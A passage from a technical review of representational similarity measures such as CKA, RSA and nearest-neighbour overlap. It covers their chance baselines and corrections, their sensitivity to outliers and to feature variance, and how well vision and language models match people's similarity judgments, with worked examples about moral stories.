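| Keep a promise | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Break a promise | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Return a wallet | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Steal a wallet | −1 | −1 | +1 |

The setting is the product of the other two columns, which makes all three features uncorrelated. Suppose also that each system represents each feature along its own direction, at right angles to the others, and let the weight w be the variance of the activations along that direction. The entry in the Gram matrix for stories i and j is then

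Kᵢⱼ = w₁·valenceᵢ·valenceⱼ + w₂·topicᵢ·topicⱼ + w₃·settingᵢ·settingⱼ

Because the features are uncorrelated, everything else in the CKA formula cancels, and the score is the cosine between the two systems' lists of weights:

CKA = (w₁w₁′ + w₂w₂′ + w₃w₃′) / (√(w₁² + w₂² + w₃²) · √(w₁′² + w₂′² + w₃′²))

Suppose the person gives valence (whether the action was good or bad) a weight of 4, topic a weight of 1, and setting a weight of 10, so they notice setting most. The model gives topic and setting the same weights but gives valence 0, so it does not represent valence at all. CKA is then 101 / (√117 · √101), or about 0.93.

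For RSA, the squared distance between two stories is four times the total weight of the features on which they differ. The six pairs fall into three groups.

| Pairs of stories | Features that differ | Person | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep and break a promise; return and steal a wallet | Valence, setting | 56 | 40 |
| Keep a promise and return a wallet; break a promise and steal a wallet | Topic, setting | 44 | 44 |
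| Keep a promise and steal a wallet; break a promise and return a wallet | Valence, topic | 20 | 4 |

The Pearson correlation between the person's distances and the model's is about 0.91. This is slightly lower than CKA only because the correlation leaves out each story's zero distance to itself. The Spearman correlation is 0.5, because the two systems disagree about which group of pairs is furthest apart. With k = 1, nearest-neighbour overlap is perfect. Both systems place keeping a promise closest to stealing a wallet, since both actions happen indoors.

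If the stories have no setting, the person's weights are (4, 1, 0). Suppose a different model has weights (1, 4, 0). It represents both valence and topic, and a probe could read either one perfectly, but it gives more weight to topic than to valence, while the person does the reverse. CKA between the person and this model is 8/17, or about 0.47, and the Pearson correlation falls to about −0.04.

| Score | Model that lacks valence | Model that has valence and topic |
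|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.93 | 0.47 |
| RSA, Pearson | 0.91 | −0.04 |
| RSA, Spearman | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Nearest neighbours, k = 1 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Nearest neighbours, k = 2 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Anyone relying on CKA or Pearson RSA would choose the model whose representations do not distinguish good actions from bad ones. Spearman RSA would not separate the two models. Nearest neighbours would give opposite answers for k = 1 and k = 2, and a researcher who did not already know which model represented valence could not tell which answer was right.

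With only four stories, a reader can still infer valence from the first model's activations, because the topic and setting together identify the story and so whether the action was good. With eight stories covering every combination of the three features, the activations would contain no information about valence. The model's CKA score would still be 0.93, and its Pearson RSA score would be about 0.92.

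### Variance is not importance

In the first comparison, valence accounts for 4/15 of the variance in the person's representation, or about 27%. Removing it lowers CKA by only 0.07, because the formula squares the weights, which makes large features count even more. If valence accounted for a tenth of the variance and a single other feature for the rest, a model could lack valence and still score 0.99.

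A feature can have a large variance for reasons unrelated to its importance. For example, a network might have many units that all respond to the setting. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) shows that duplicating a feature or scaling it up changes how much it contributes to CKA. Two systems can therefore share the same core features and still get a low score.

In *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024) prove that linear CKA is the average agreement between linear readouts from two systems, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The average is taken over many random sets of target values. For each set, every input is given a target value, and a readout is trained on each system to predict those values. The readouts have to keep their weights small, which makes high-variance features easier to use. Whether an action is good or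 bad is only one possible set of targets, so the average can hide poor agreement on it.

They also suggest comparing readouts for a single task when researchers have a specific hypothesis. In the example, the task would be valence. The first model's readout would be zero for every story, so it wouldn't agree with the person's at all. The second model's readout would match the person's except in scale. This ranks the models correctly, but someone first has to label the stories as good or bad, and the comparison covers only that distinction, not how the model relates good and bad to anything else.

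Another remedy is to choose the inputs more carefully. If the stories did not mention the setting, the first model's weights would be (0, 1, 0) and its CKA score with the person would fall from 0.93 to 0.24, which would expose the problem. But the second model would still score only 0.47. Careful selection also requires knowing which irrelevant features to remove or vary. *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* (Pohl, Walker and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an experiment on how the brain represents the ripeness of apples. If all the ripe apples are red and all the unripe ones are green, a brain response to colour will look like a response to ripeness. Similarly, if every good action in a set of stories took place indoors and every bad one outdoors, a model that represented only the setting would perfectly match a person who represented only valence.

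The choice of score often matters less with real data than it does in this example. *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* (2025) compared people's brain activity as they looked at scenes, and repeated the analysis with different scores. Across brain regions, the Pearson and Spearman versions of RSA gave almost identical results, with a correlation of 0.99. CKA's results correlated with Pearson RSA's at 0.91, though CKA scored one visual region higher and early visual areas lower, apparently because it is sensitive to a few dominant components. Agreement like this makes a broad pattern more believable, but all three scores could still miss a concept that accounts for only a small part of the variance.

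## Controlled tests of the similarity scores

The best way to find out what a similarity score measures is to test it on cases where researchers already know the right answer. They have compared systems that have nothing in common, changed networks without changing what they do, and tried to pick out a known network from several candidates. CKA and RSA gave misleading results in each kind of test. Some of the errors are easy to correct, but correcting others requires knowing in advance which concept to look for.

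### Agreement by chance

Two unrelated systems should have a similarity score of about zero. In *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024) tested whether this holds for CKA, using tables of random numbers. They kept one table fixed, with 1,024 imaginary inputs and 1,024 units, and compared it with others that had between 10 and 250,000 units. CKA rose with the number of units, even though the tables were unrelated.

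They also give an approximate formula for this null baseline. For n inputs and two random systems with P units each, it reduces to

CKA ≈ P / (P + n + 1)

Two random systems score about 0.80 with 1,024 inputs and 4,096 units, and about 0.07 with 10,000 inputs and 768 units. Real activations usually vary along fewer directions than there are units, so their baseline is lower, but it still rises with the width of the network and falls as the number of inputs grows.

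The error comes from the diagonal of the Gram matrix, where each input is paired with itself. If there are many units and few inputs, any two random patterns are almost at right angles, so the entries off the diagonal are relatively small. Both systems' Gram matrices are then mostly diagonal, and CKA counts the matching diagonals as agreement. Debiased CKA sets the diagonal to zero and makes some smaller adjustments. It can range from −1 to 1, and it stayed near zero for all the random tables. Kornblith and colleagues described this version in 2019, but researchers have continued to publish results using ordinary CKA.

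Murphy and colleagues tested similarity scores against a shuffled control by comparing two image classifiers with recordings of people's brains. Three people had viewed pictures in a functional MRI scanner, and the researchers used 720 of these pictures. For magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures magnetic fields outside the head, they used 1,854. They also shuffled the recordings, so that a classifier's response to one picture was compared with a person's response to another. Ordinary CKA rose across the classifiers' layers with both the real and the shuffled recordings. Debiased CKA was zero for the shuffled recordings, slightly positive for the real MRI recordings and zero for the real MEG recordings. Without the shuffled comparison, a researcher could have mistaken the rise in ordinary CKA for a match between the classifiers and the MEG data.

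Nearest-neighbour overlap has a much lower baseline. Two unrelated systems share k/(n − 1) of their neighbours on average, regardless of how wide the systems are. For k = 10 and n = 1,024 inputs, this is about 1%.

Using more inputs also helps. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) reports that most versions of CKA became stable at 10,000 images, while a version that gives more weight to close neighbours needed 30,000. *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2020) describes how to calculate CKA in small batches, which avoids holding all the activations in memory at once. But a researcher who writes moral stories by hand will have far fewer than 10,000 inputs, so they will need a corrected score.

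### Choosing the best layer

Researchers rarely know which layer of one model corresponds to which layer of another, so they often compare every pair and report the highest score. A 12-layer model and a 24-layer model have 288 pairs of layers, and the highest of 288 chance scores will be higher than a typical one. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić simulated pairs of models whose layers were all random. The best CKA score was higher for models with 128 layers than for models with 2. Larger models tend to be both wider and deeper, and both width and depth can raise their raw scores regardless of what they have learned.

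The correction they propose works for any similarity score:

1. Calculate the score for every pair of layers and record the highest.
2. Shuffle the inputs for one of the models, using the same shuffle in every layer, and record the highest score again.
3. Repeat the shuffle many times. They used 200 shuffles in their simulations.
4. Pool the real score with the shuffled ones and find the threshold τ that only about 5% of them exceed.
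5. If the real score s is above τ, rescale it to (s − τ)/(1 − τ). Otherwise, report zero.

A raw score of 0.85 with a threshold of 0.80 becomes 0.25, and a raw score of 0.30 with a threshold of 0.05 becomes 0.26, so these very different raw scores are about equally far above chance. Each shuffle has to repeat the search for the best layers. When the researchers corrected each pair of layers separately and then took the highest result, the scores still rose with depth.

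In simulations with 128 to 4,096 inputs and 128 to 2,048 units, the corrected scores stayed at zero for unrelated systems, and the false alarm rate was at most 5%. The method detected real relationships more often as they became stronger.

A corrected score above zero is still weak evidence of a shared concept, because shuffling only tests whether the systems are related at all. Two models that represented nothing except the length of each story would pass. The shuffle also assumes that the inputs are interchangeable, so if a researcher uses ten versions of each story, the shuffle has to keep those ten together.

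Similarity scores also depend on which activations are used to represent an input, which neither correction addresses. Wang, Isola and Cheung (2026), in *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)*, gave a language model picture captions, asked it to imagine each scene, and compared its activations with a vision model's activations for the pictures. With the same model and captions, debiased CKA was 0.184 when they averaged the language model's activations over the prompt and 0.410 when they averaged over the text it then wrote.

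### What remains of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis

These errors matter for Huh and colleagues' claim that AI models are converging on a shared representation of reality as they become more capable. Much of the evidence for this claim comes from comparing small models with large ones, where width and depth distort the scores most.

Gröger and colleagues repeated the original comparison with 204 pairs of vision and language models and 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia. The vision models processed the pictures, and the language models processed the captions. For each measure, the researchers calculated the correlation between the similarity scores and the language models' capability. After correction, this correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for linear CKA but stayed near 0.85 for nearest-neighbour overlap.

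A correlation of 0.45 is consistent with some convergence in the overall arrangement of the inputs, but the corrected CKA scores did not rise systematically with model size. A version of CKA restricted to short distances showed no alignment after correction, so the models seem to place the same inputs near each other, but not at the same distances. The researchers call this narrower claim the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's student, who wrote about relations between things.

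*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that this comparison mixes up two differences. Nearest-neighbour overlap is local and ignores exact distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. To separate the two, the paper introduces a global measure that ignores exact distances. It uses the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects every input. The procedure for building the tree starts with each input as its own group, goes through the possible links from shortest to longest, and keeps a link only if it joins two separate groups. With 1,024 inputs, the tree has 1,023 links. The score is the proportion of links that two models' trees share.

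On the same 204 pairs, every score was above chance, and the scores generally rose with capability. The researchers conclude that agreement about which inputs are related extends beyond local neighbourhoods. However, the tree is itself partly local, because it always includes the link from each input to its nearest neighbour, and these make up at least half of its links. This may partly explain why its scores correlated at 0.97 with nearest-neighbour overlap.

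Their second test is more informative. They kept the shared links but gave each one a weight that depends on how well the two models agree about its length:

weight = exp(−|log d_A − log d_B| / τ)

Here d_A and d_B are the link's lengths in the two models after rescaling, and τ (not the threshold above) sets how much disagreement to tolerate. The table shows how much of the original score remained.

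| τ | Nearest neighbours | Spanning tree |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

At the setting in the last row, a mismatch of just 1% removes almost two-thirds of a link's weight, so the result is less dramatic than it looks. The losses are about what you would expect if the models' distances typically differed by 15% or 20%. The researchers place more emphasis on another finding, that the more closely distances had to agree, the less the scores rose with capability.

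All of these comparisons are between one model and another, so they leave open whether people share the same neighbourhoods.

### When one input or feature dominates

Correcting for chance does not help if the score gives a real relationship too much or too little weight. In *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022) found that they could easily change a network's CKA score without substantially changing what the network does. CKA is sensitive to moving the representations of some inputs while leaving the others in place, and moving a single one can be enough to change the score.

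Suppose you take one typical input out of n and move its representation very far from the others. That input then dominates the new Gram matrix, and CKA between the old and new representations approaches

√D / n

where D is roughly the number of directions along which the original activations vary. With 1,000 inputs and D = 25, the score falls to 0.005. If the input was on the correct side of a classifier's boundary and moved further from it, the classifier would still give the same answer for every input.

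Moving one input affects other scores much less. That input appears in only 0.2% of the pairs, so an RSA score based on rank order would hardly change, and nearest-neighbour overlap would typically fall by about 0.002. A large gap between CKA and these scores is therefore a reason to check for outliers.

A feature that dominates every input is harder to deal with. In the four-action example, a model that did not represent whether an action was good or bad scored 0.93 because it matched the person on features with more variance. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) found in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* that ordinary training produces such differences in variance even when a network has learned every feature equally well.

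In the researchers' simplest experiment, a small network received 32 on/off inputs and had to report two features. The easy one was whether a particular input was on, and the hard one was whether an odd number of four other inputs were on. The network learned to report both perfectly on new examples, but the easy feature accounted for far more of the variance in its last hidden layer. When the researchers kept only the two directions with the most variance, they could still read the easy feature perfectly, but they needed at least four to read the hard one better than chance.

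The network used the hard feature despite its low variance. The researchers calculated the average difference in activations between inputs with and without each feature, then added or subtracted that difference. This reversed the network's answer about that feature for every input without affecting its answers about the other feature, except when the change was extremely large. Reversing the answer about the hard feature took a smaller change than reversing the answer about the other feature.

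They then trained many networks on different pairs of features and compared them with RSA. Sometimes a network looked more similar to networks computing entirely different features than to another network computing the same ones. A distance that ignores the overall size of the activations gave similar results.

Features that were rarer in the training data, or that the network learned later, also tended to have less variance. But some image networks represented shape more strongly than colour, although colour was easier to learn. One common training method also slightly favoured hard features when combined with dropout, which randomly switches off units. Because of these exceptions, researchers can't correct for the bias by giving complex features a standard amount of extra weight.

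This may make moral concepts especially easy to miss, because many of them, like "broken promise", depend on how events relate. In related experiments with pictures, Lampinen and colleagues found that features of single objects generally had more variance than whether two objects were the same or different, although the gap had mostly disappeared by the networks' last hidden layer. The kind of steering they used is a better test for a single concept than an overall score.

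### When equivalent networks look different

A low score can also be misleading. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) gives an example with four neurons that encode the direction of an arrow. Each neuron responds to half of all directions and most strongly to one preferred direction. The preferred directions are spaced 90 degrees apart.

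Suppose the preferred directions are north, east, south and west. An arrow pointing in one of these directions activates only one neuron, so the four arrows' representations do not overlap. If all four preferred directions are turned by 45 degrees, each arrow activates two neurons and shares one of them with each neighbouring arrow. Neighbouring arrows' representations are now half as similar to each other as each is to itself. For these four arrows, linear CKA between the two codes is about 0.82, even though both codes contain the same information and a simple readout can recover the arrow's direction perfectly from either.

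Rotating the representation doesn't change the scores, but turning the neurons' preferred directions is not such a rotation, because it changes the angles between the representations of different arrows. This doesn't affect any task that treats all directions alike, though it could matter if, for example, north had a special meaning.

The researchers found the same effect after training 1,000 small networks to compress and reproduce 180 rotated versions of one handwritten Japanese character. Each network's units settled on preferred angles with an arbitrary offset. The offset had no clear relationship to how well a network reproduced the images (a correlation of 0.03), but CKA between two networks was lower the more their offsets differed (a correlation of −0.91).

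Adding more neurons reduces the problem if each still responds to half of all directions. In the arrow example, the similarity between neighbouring arrows can vary by 0.5 with four neurons but only by about 0.004 with 40. But training can undo this benefit. In one simulation, a network's 15 neurons gradually lined up along just four directions. No general remedy exists yet, because a score that ignored these differences would have to account for the symmetry in the inputs, which researchers often don't know. They could at least train several copies of one network and compare them to see how low the scores can fall when nothing important differs.

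### Picking out a known network

Neuroscientists often rank models of the brain by how well they match recordings, but they can't check whether the top model is right, because they don't know how the brain works. In *System Identification of Neural Systems*, Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023) replaced the brain with an artificial network whose design they knew and tested whether the usual methods could pick out that design from six candidates. The candidates included convolutional networks, a transformer and CORnet-S, a network whose recurrent connections feed activity back.

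The test was easier than it would be with a brain because there was no measurement noise and one candidate always had the correct design, though it was usually trained from a different random starting point. The researchers showed every network 3,200 images of synthetic objects and recorded 3,000 units in each layer of the target.

CKA gave the correct design the highest score for every target tested, although some wrong designs came close. When every unit in the target was recorded, the correct design scored clearly higher than the others. Linear regression, which predicts each of the target's units from a candidate's activations, gave a wrong design the highest score for several layers. For example, CORnet-S, which has recurrent connections, scored highest for some layers of ResNet18. A researcher who trusted that result would have wrongly concluded that ResNet18 has recurrent connections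 too.

In a harder test, the researchers checked whether the scores could identify a general type of design when no candidate was an exact match. They compared 12 convolutional networks and 14 transformers with three targets and counted the layers for which the two types' scores did not differ significantly.

| Target | Type | CKA | Regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG13 | Convolutional | 1 of 12 layers | 3 of 12 layers |
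| ResNet34 | Convolutional | 7 of 18 layers | 6 of 18 layers |
| ViT-L/16 | Transformer | 7 of 24 layers | 1 of 24 layers |

Even where the average scores differed, individual networks varied so much that a researcher with only a few candidates could easily choose the wrong type.

Realistic images also separated the candidates better than images of texture and noise, and Han and colleagues recommend using more natural images. But they had only 135 texture and noise images, compared with at least 3,000 in each of the other sets. They also used ordinary CKA, which would give two random systems with 3,000 units a score of about 0.96 on 135 inputs. The small number of images may therefore explain part of the difference.

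A similarity measure that fails to identify a network's design may still be useful to people who want to judge the network's values. A convolutional network and a transformer could have the same concept of cruelty, and a good measure of shared concepts should then give them a high score. A more relevant test would use networks that researchers had trained to have or lack a particular concept. The experiments by Lampinen and colleagues come closest to this, and in them, RSA sometimes ranked the networks wrongly.

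### Comparing concept by concept

A single score can hide disagreement about an important concept, so some researchers divide the representations into concepts before comparing them. In *Beyond Scalars*, Vielhaben, Bareeva and colleagues (2024) do this by clustering. They record a model's activations for many images, compress them into at most 50 dimensions while trying to keep nearby points together, and look for dense clusters. They treat each cluster as a concept and score each image from 0 to 1 by how strongly it belongs to that cluster.

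To compare concept α in one model with concept β in another, they take every pair of images and ask how differently the two concepts separate them:

distance = average over pairs of | |P_α(i) − P_α(j)| − |Q_β(i) − Q_β(j)| |

P_α(i) measures how strongly image i belongs to the first concept, and Q_β(i) measures how strongly it belongs to the second. If one concept separates a pair of images and the other does not, the distance increases. This can show which concepts two models share and which only one has. The researchers applied the method to four vision transformers with the same architecture but different training, and found that models trained with more supervision had less semantic structure in their representations.

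This measure also needs a null baseline. Suppose two concepts each cover 1% of the images and share none. Neither concept separates most pairs of images, so the two disagree about only 4% of pairs, and their similarity would be 0.96. A researcher looking for a rare concept such as betrayal would have to compare the result with shuffled data. The clusters are also unnamed, so someone still has to look at the images and decide what each one represents.

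*A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues, 2026) uses sparse autoencoders instead. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to rebuild a model's activations by combining a few entries from a large dictionary, and researchers treat each entry as a concept. The paper separates two properties that earlier work often gave the same name. Translation means you can reconstruct one model's activations from a description of the input in the other model's concepts. Concept consistency means the concepts match one to one, so that the same entry is active for the same inputs in both models.

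The researchers built a benchmark, InterVenchA, that measures the two properties separately. It includes interventions on concepts, which test whether a concept learned in one model carries over to another. They trained autoencoders on three vision models, using different training objectives that all included reconstructing each model's own activations.

| Additional training objective | Translation | Concept consistency |
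|---|---|---|
| None | 0.14 | 0.00 |
| Translation | 0.73 | 0.22 |
| Consistency | 0.14 | 0.60 |
| Both | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| Both, but matching only overall statistics | 0.14 | 0.00 |
| Both, matching overall statistics and 1% of inputs individually | 0.73 | 0.80 |

Training for one property did not reliably produce the other, so a researcher could translate well between two models and still be wrong to assume that a concept in one has a counterpart in the other. Matching only the two models' overall statistics failed completely on consistency, but giving the autoencoders the correct pairing for 1% of inputs fixed this.

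Unlike most work on similarity scores, this study checked the benchmark against people's judgments. Participants saw the images that most strongly activated a concept in one model and chose which of two other sets came from the matching concept in another model. The odds of choosing correctly were 1.5 times as high for concepts with high alignment scores as for concepts with low ones, and 2.75 times as high as for concepts from autoencoders not trained to align. If participants were only guessing in that last condition, they would have been right about 73% of the time for concepts with high scores. The benchmark therefore measures something that people can recognise, at least in images, but many of the matches would not be obvious.

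A sparse autoencoder can also miss the concept that matters. Lampinen and colleagues point out that it learns by reducing the error in rebuilding activations, which favours features with high variance. A moral concept with little variance might never get its own entry in the dictionary, and researchers then could not tell by comparing entries whether two models share it. To check for a particular concept, they would still need a probe and a steering test.

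## Comparing models with people's similarity judgments

The last two sections mostly compared networks with each other. To test whether a model relates things as people do, researchers can ask people which things are alike and compare their judgments with the model's. The largest datasets of these judgments cover photographs of everyday objects. On some of these datasets, the best models now agree with the majority more often than an individual person does. However, researchers trained those models on people's answers, and agreement about objects is weak evidence of agreement about harm or fairness.

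### How people's choices reveal their concepts

Researchers mainly use three tasks to collect people's similarity judgments. In a rating task, people score how similar two things are, for example from 0 to 10. This is simple, but one person's 7 may be another person's 5. In an arrangement task, people move pictures around a screen until the distances between them reflect how similar they are, so one screen of 20 pictures provides 190 distances. In an odd-one-out task, people see three pictures and pick the one least like the others. The choice is obvious for a cat, a dog and a candelabra, but harder for a knife, a table and a candelabra. People don't give numbers in this task, so differences in how they would use a scale don't matter.

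The main odd-one-out dataset uses THINGS, a collection of photographs of 1,854 kinds of object. More than 12,000 people have given 4.7 million answers. The objects form about a billion possible triplets, so researchers fit a statistical model to predict the answers for triplets nobody has judged. One such model, VICE, describes each object with 45 numbers, chosen so that the two objects people don't pick as the odd one out tend to have similar numbers. Many of these numbers are easy to interpret, such as whether something is an animal or a food.

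A vision model can take the same test without understanding any instructions. Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022), in *Human Alignment of Neural Network Representations*, gave networks the three pictures, recorded the activations in a late layer, and calculated the cosine similarity S for each pair. The picture left out of the most similar pair counts as the network's answer. A standard formula turns the similarities into probabilities:

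P(a and b belong together) = exp(S_ab) / (exp(S_ab) + exp(S_ac) + exp(S_bc))

Guessing is 33% accurate. No model can reach 100%, because people often disagree about the same triplet. To estimate the reliability ceiling for THINGS, researchers gave 1,000 triplets to 25 people each and found that a perfect model would match about 67% of individual answers. A model that scores 50% is therefore about halfway between guessing and the ceiling. For arrangement tasks, researchers usually compare the model's distances with people's using RSA.

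### What makes a vision model agree with people

Muttenthaler and colleagues tested a wide range of vision models and found that those better at recognising objects were barely better at matching people's odd-one-out choices. Accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of sorting photographs into 1,000 categories, had a correlation of only 0.10 with odd-one-out accuracy. Making a network larger did not help either. Scores depended much more on the training objective than on the architecture. After the researchers fitted a linear transformation to each model's activations, the best models were those trained on pictures with captions or on a very large and varied collection of pictures. Two arrangement datasets showed the same overall pattern.

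The researchers also sorted the triplets by which VICE dimension best explained people's choice. Networks generally represented food and animals well, but did worse on royal and sports-related objects. Even on triplets where VICE predicted that people would nearly all agree, models trained only on ImageNet made many mistakes, while models trained on captions made almost none. Before any fitting, however, the caption-trained models were among the worst on vehicles. A model's overall score is therefore a poor guide to whether it shares a particular concept. Dimensions that influenced people's choices less were also harder to recover, and they barely affect the overall score.

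A network can also give the same answer as a person for a different reason. In *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025) treated the image classifier VGG-16 as if it were a participant. They generated its answers to 20 million triplets and derived 70 dimensions, compared with 68 for people. Two raters judged what each dimension was about. People's dimensions mostly concerned what an object is, while many of the network's concerned how it looks, such as round, green or stringy, or mixed the two. Four other networks had a similar visual bias. Such a network might pick the candelabra as the odd one out because the cat and dog are both furry, and then misjudge an animal that has no fur.

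Other evidence suggests that meaning matters more to people than appearance. *What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception* (2026) reports that language models' representations of picture captions matched people's similarity judgments better than vision models' representations of the pictures. *Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models* broke down the representations of 162 vision models into dimensions and found that the dimensions that recur across models are easier for people to interpret. The more widely shared half of each model's dimensions predicted 42% of people's odd-one-out choices, against 37% for the other half. The shared dimensions are therefore somewhat closer to what people perceive, though 42% is not far above guessing.

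### AligNet

If ordinary training does not produce human-like similarities, researchers can train for them directly. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, developed a method called AligNet. Fine-tuning needs far more judgments than people could provide, so the method uses a model to imitate them:

1. Take a large model trained on pictures and captions, called the teacher, and fit a linear transformation that makes its activations predict people's answers on THINGS, including how divided people are likely to be. This raised the teacher's accuracy from 44% to 62%.
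2. Use the teacher to sort the ImageNet pictures into clusters. Draw ten million triplets, each with two pictures from one cluster and one from another, and record the probability the teacher gives to each possible answer.
3. Fine-tune other vision models, called students, to produce the same probabilities, with a penalty for moving too far from their original weights.

To test the students, the researchers collected Levels, a new odd-one-out dataset that covers three levels of abstraction. It has answers from 473 people, with five people answering each triplet. The table shows the range of scores for seven student models before and after fine-tuning, along with scores for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which answered the same questions in words.

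| Pictures in the triplet | Before | After | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Human reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three different categories | 35–57% | 66–69% | 61% | 62% |
| All from one category | 41–63% | 59–63% | 61% | 66% |
| Two from one category, one from another | 70–94% | 93–94% | 90% | 89% |

Before fine-tuning, the largest image classifier was the clearest example of a model that grouped pictures of the same kind of animal but didn't capture how that animal relates to other things. It scored 94% when two of the three pictures came from the same category, but only 35%, close to guessing, when all three came from different categories. A smaller version of the classifier represented lizards as similar to some plants and fruits, apparently because of their texture, colour or background. AligNet moved the lizards closer to other animals.

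The improvement depended on the human data. Students trained with a teacher not fitted to people's answers scored only 49–59% on triplets from three different categories. A separate experiment used cases where an AligNet model disagreed with a model trained without the human data. Every participant agreed with the AligNet model more often.

### What a score above the human ceiling means

All seven AligNet models beat the human reliability score on two of the three levels in the Levels dataset. The human score is not the maximum a model can reach, because it measures how often one person agrees with the majority of the other people who saw the same triplet, while a model's score measures how often it agrees with the majority of everyone who saw it.

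Suppose four of five people pick a canoe as the odd one out in a triplet. A model that picks the canoe gets full marks, but human reliability is 80%, because only four of the five people match the majority when each is compared with the other four. If every triplet were like this, a model could score 100%. The ceiling for THINGS is different because the model has to predict individual answers, and it has no way to tell who will dissent.

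A score above human reliability on Levels therefore means the model predicts the typical answer better than a typical person does, not that it shares people's concepts more fully than people share them with each other. Even the best AligNet model disagreed with the majority on nearly a third of the triplets whose pictures came from three different categories. Some of those disagreements may not matter much, since the majority can be very narrow when five people choose among three pictures.

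### Language models

In *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs*, Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025) gave 77 open language models the names of 128 objects from THINGS and asked which of two objects was more similar to a third. They used each model's 35,000 answers to build a map of the objects, then rotated, shifted and rescaled that map to measure how well it fitted one based on people's answers.

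The strongest predictor of a good fit was instruction tuning, or training a model to follow instructions. Larger models also matched people better, with a correlation of 0.45 between size and fit. But they tend to differ in other ways too, and size made no significant difference once the researchers controlled for these. Layer width and the length of text a model could process still made a significant difference. This broadly agrees with the finding that size alone does not make vision models more human-like, although the largest language model in the study had only 42 billion parameters.

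The result for instruction tuning is harder to interpret. A model without it may have human-like concepts and still answer badly because it tends to continue the text instead of answering the question. The researchers chose to compare answers because there is no agreed way to choose which layers of very different models to compare. But we can't tell from answers alone whether instruction tuning improves a model's concepts or just its ability to take the test.

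A model's answers can still show which distinctions it makes. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) describes a study in which Du and colleagues collected odd-one-out judgments from people, ChatGPT-3.5 and an early Gemini model, and derived 66 dimensions from each set. Many of the models' dimensions, such as "animal-related", were easy to interpret, and the models' maps of the objects strongly resembled people's.

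### Similarity depends on context

All these methods assume that two things have one fixed degree of similarity. The psychologist Amos Tversky argued in 1977 that similarity can't be a distance, because people's judgments depend on context and are not always symmetric. A distance is the same in both directions, but someone might say that a son resembles his father and find it odd to say that the father resembles his son. In 1986, Robert Nosofsky showed that distances can still predict people's judgments very well if the weight of each dimension can change with the context.

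Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues (2026), in *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment*, built Nosofsky's idea into a model. In one of their examples, the three pictures show a dog, a canoe and a horse-drawn cart. A model that ignores context leaves out the dog, because the other two are vehicles. But when there is also a picture of a deer for context, people leave out the canoe, because the other two pictures contain animals. The researchers calculate the similarity of pictures i and j in context c as

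s(i, j | c) = xᵢᵀ A_c xⱼ

where xᵢ and xⱼ are the pictures' representations and the matrix A_c, which a small network calculates from the context picture, sets how much each direction counts.

Three AligNet models had an average accuracy of 58% on this task. Retraining them on the task without the context raised the average to 59%, and adding the context raised it to 68%. However, the test favours models that use context. In the original experiment, people saw a central picture surrounded by eight others and chose the two most like it. The researchers made triplets from the two chosen pictures and one rejected picture, and used the central picture as the context. A model that ignored the context was missing the picture people had compared the others with, so some of the improvement may come just from supplying it.

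Context probably matters at least as much for moral comparisons. Lying to spare someone's feelings is like lying on a tax return if the question is about honesty, but not if it is about kindness. A model could match people's judgments in one context but not the other, and a single table of distances would not show this.

### Disagreement between people

Researchers usually combine many people's answers before comparing them with a model. If half the people think a penguin is more like a chicken and half think it is more like a whale, the average puts the penguin midway between the two, though there may be no one who sees it that way.

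Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, asked 1,799 people similarity questions about animals or American politicians. People gave the same answer 88% of the time when they saw a question again, so most of their answers weren't random. The researchers then grouped people whose answers were similar, allowing for this inconsistency. They estimated that their sample held between 5 and 13 versions of each animal concept, and between 9 and 19 of each politician. The chance that two people shared the same version ranged from 14% to 70% for animals and from 13% to 33% for politicians. People tended to expect about two-thirds of others to agree with them, even when almost nobody did. With politicians, it is hard to tell whether people have different concepts or different opinions, and the same is likely to be true of concepts like fairness.

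Some differences between people are easier to handle than others. *The shape of individual differences in judgment* (Higashi, 2026) analysed ten datasets with about 20,000 people in total. When people judged faces, they seemed to use the same dimensions and differ mainly in how much weight they gave each one. When they rated artworks, 28% of people had the opposite preference from the average between abstract and figurative works, though they could still share the distinction itself. That share was much smaller when a different group rated the same artworks, so the results also depend on whom researchers ask.

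One remedy is to model individuals. Higashi's method needs only 10 to 20 judgments from a person to predict their other judgments better than the average does, although the improvement is often modest. For one set of faces, the correlation with people's arrangements rose from 0.30 to 0.34.

A model can also match people well on average without reflecting how much people differ. *Who Owns That?* (2026) compared 108 people's judgments about ownership with those of 24 versions of language models. The models' judgments matched people's about as closely as people's matched each other's, but the models agreed with one another much more than people did. Someone who consulted several models would therefore get a narrower range of views than someone who consulted several people.

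### Training on the measure

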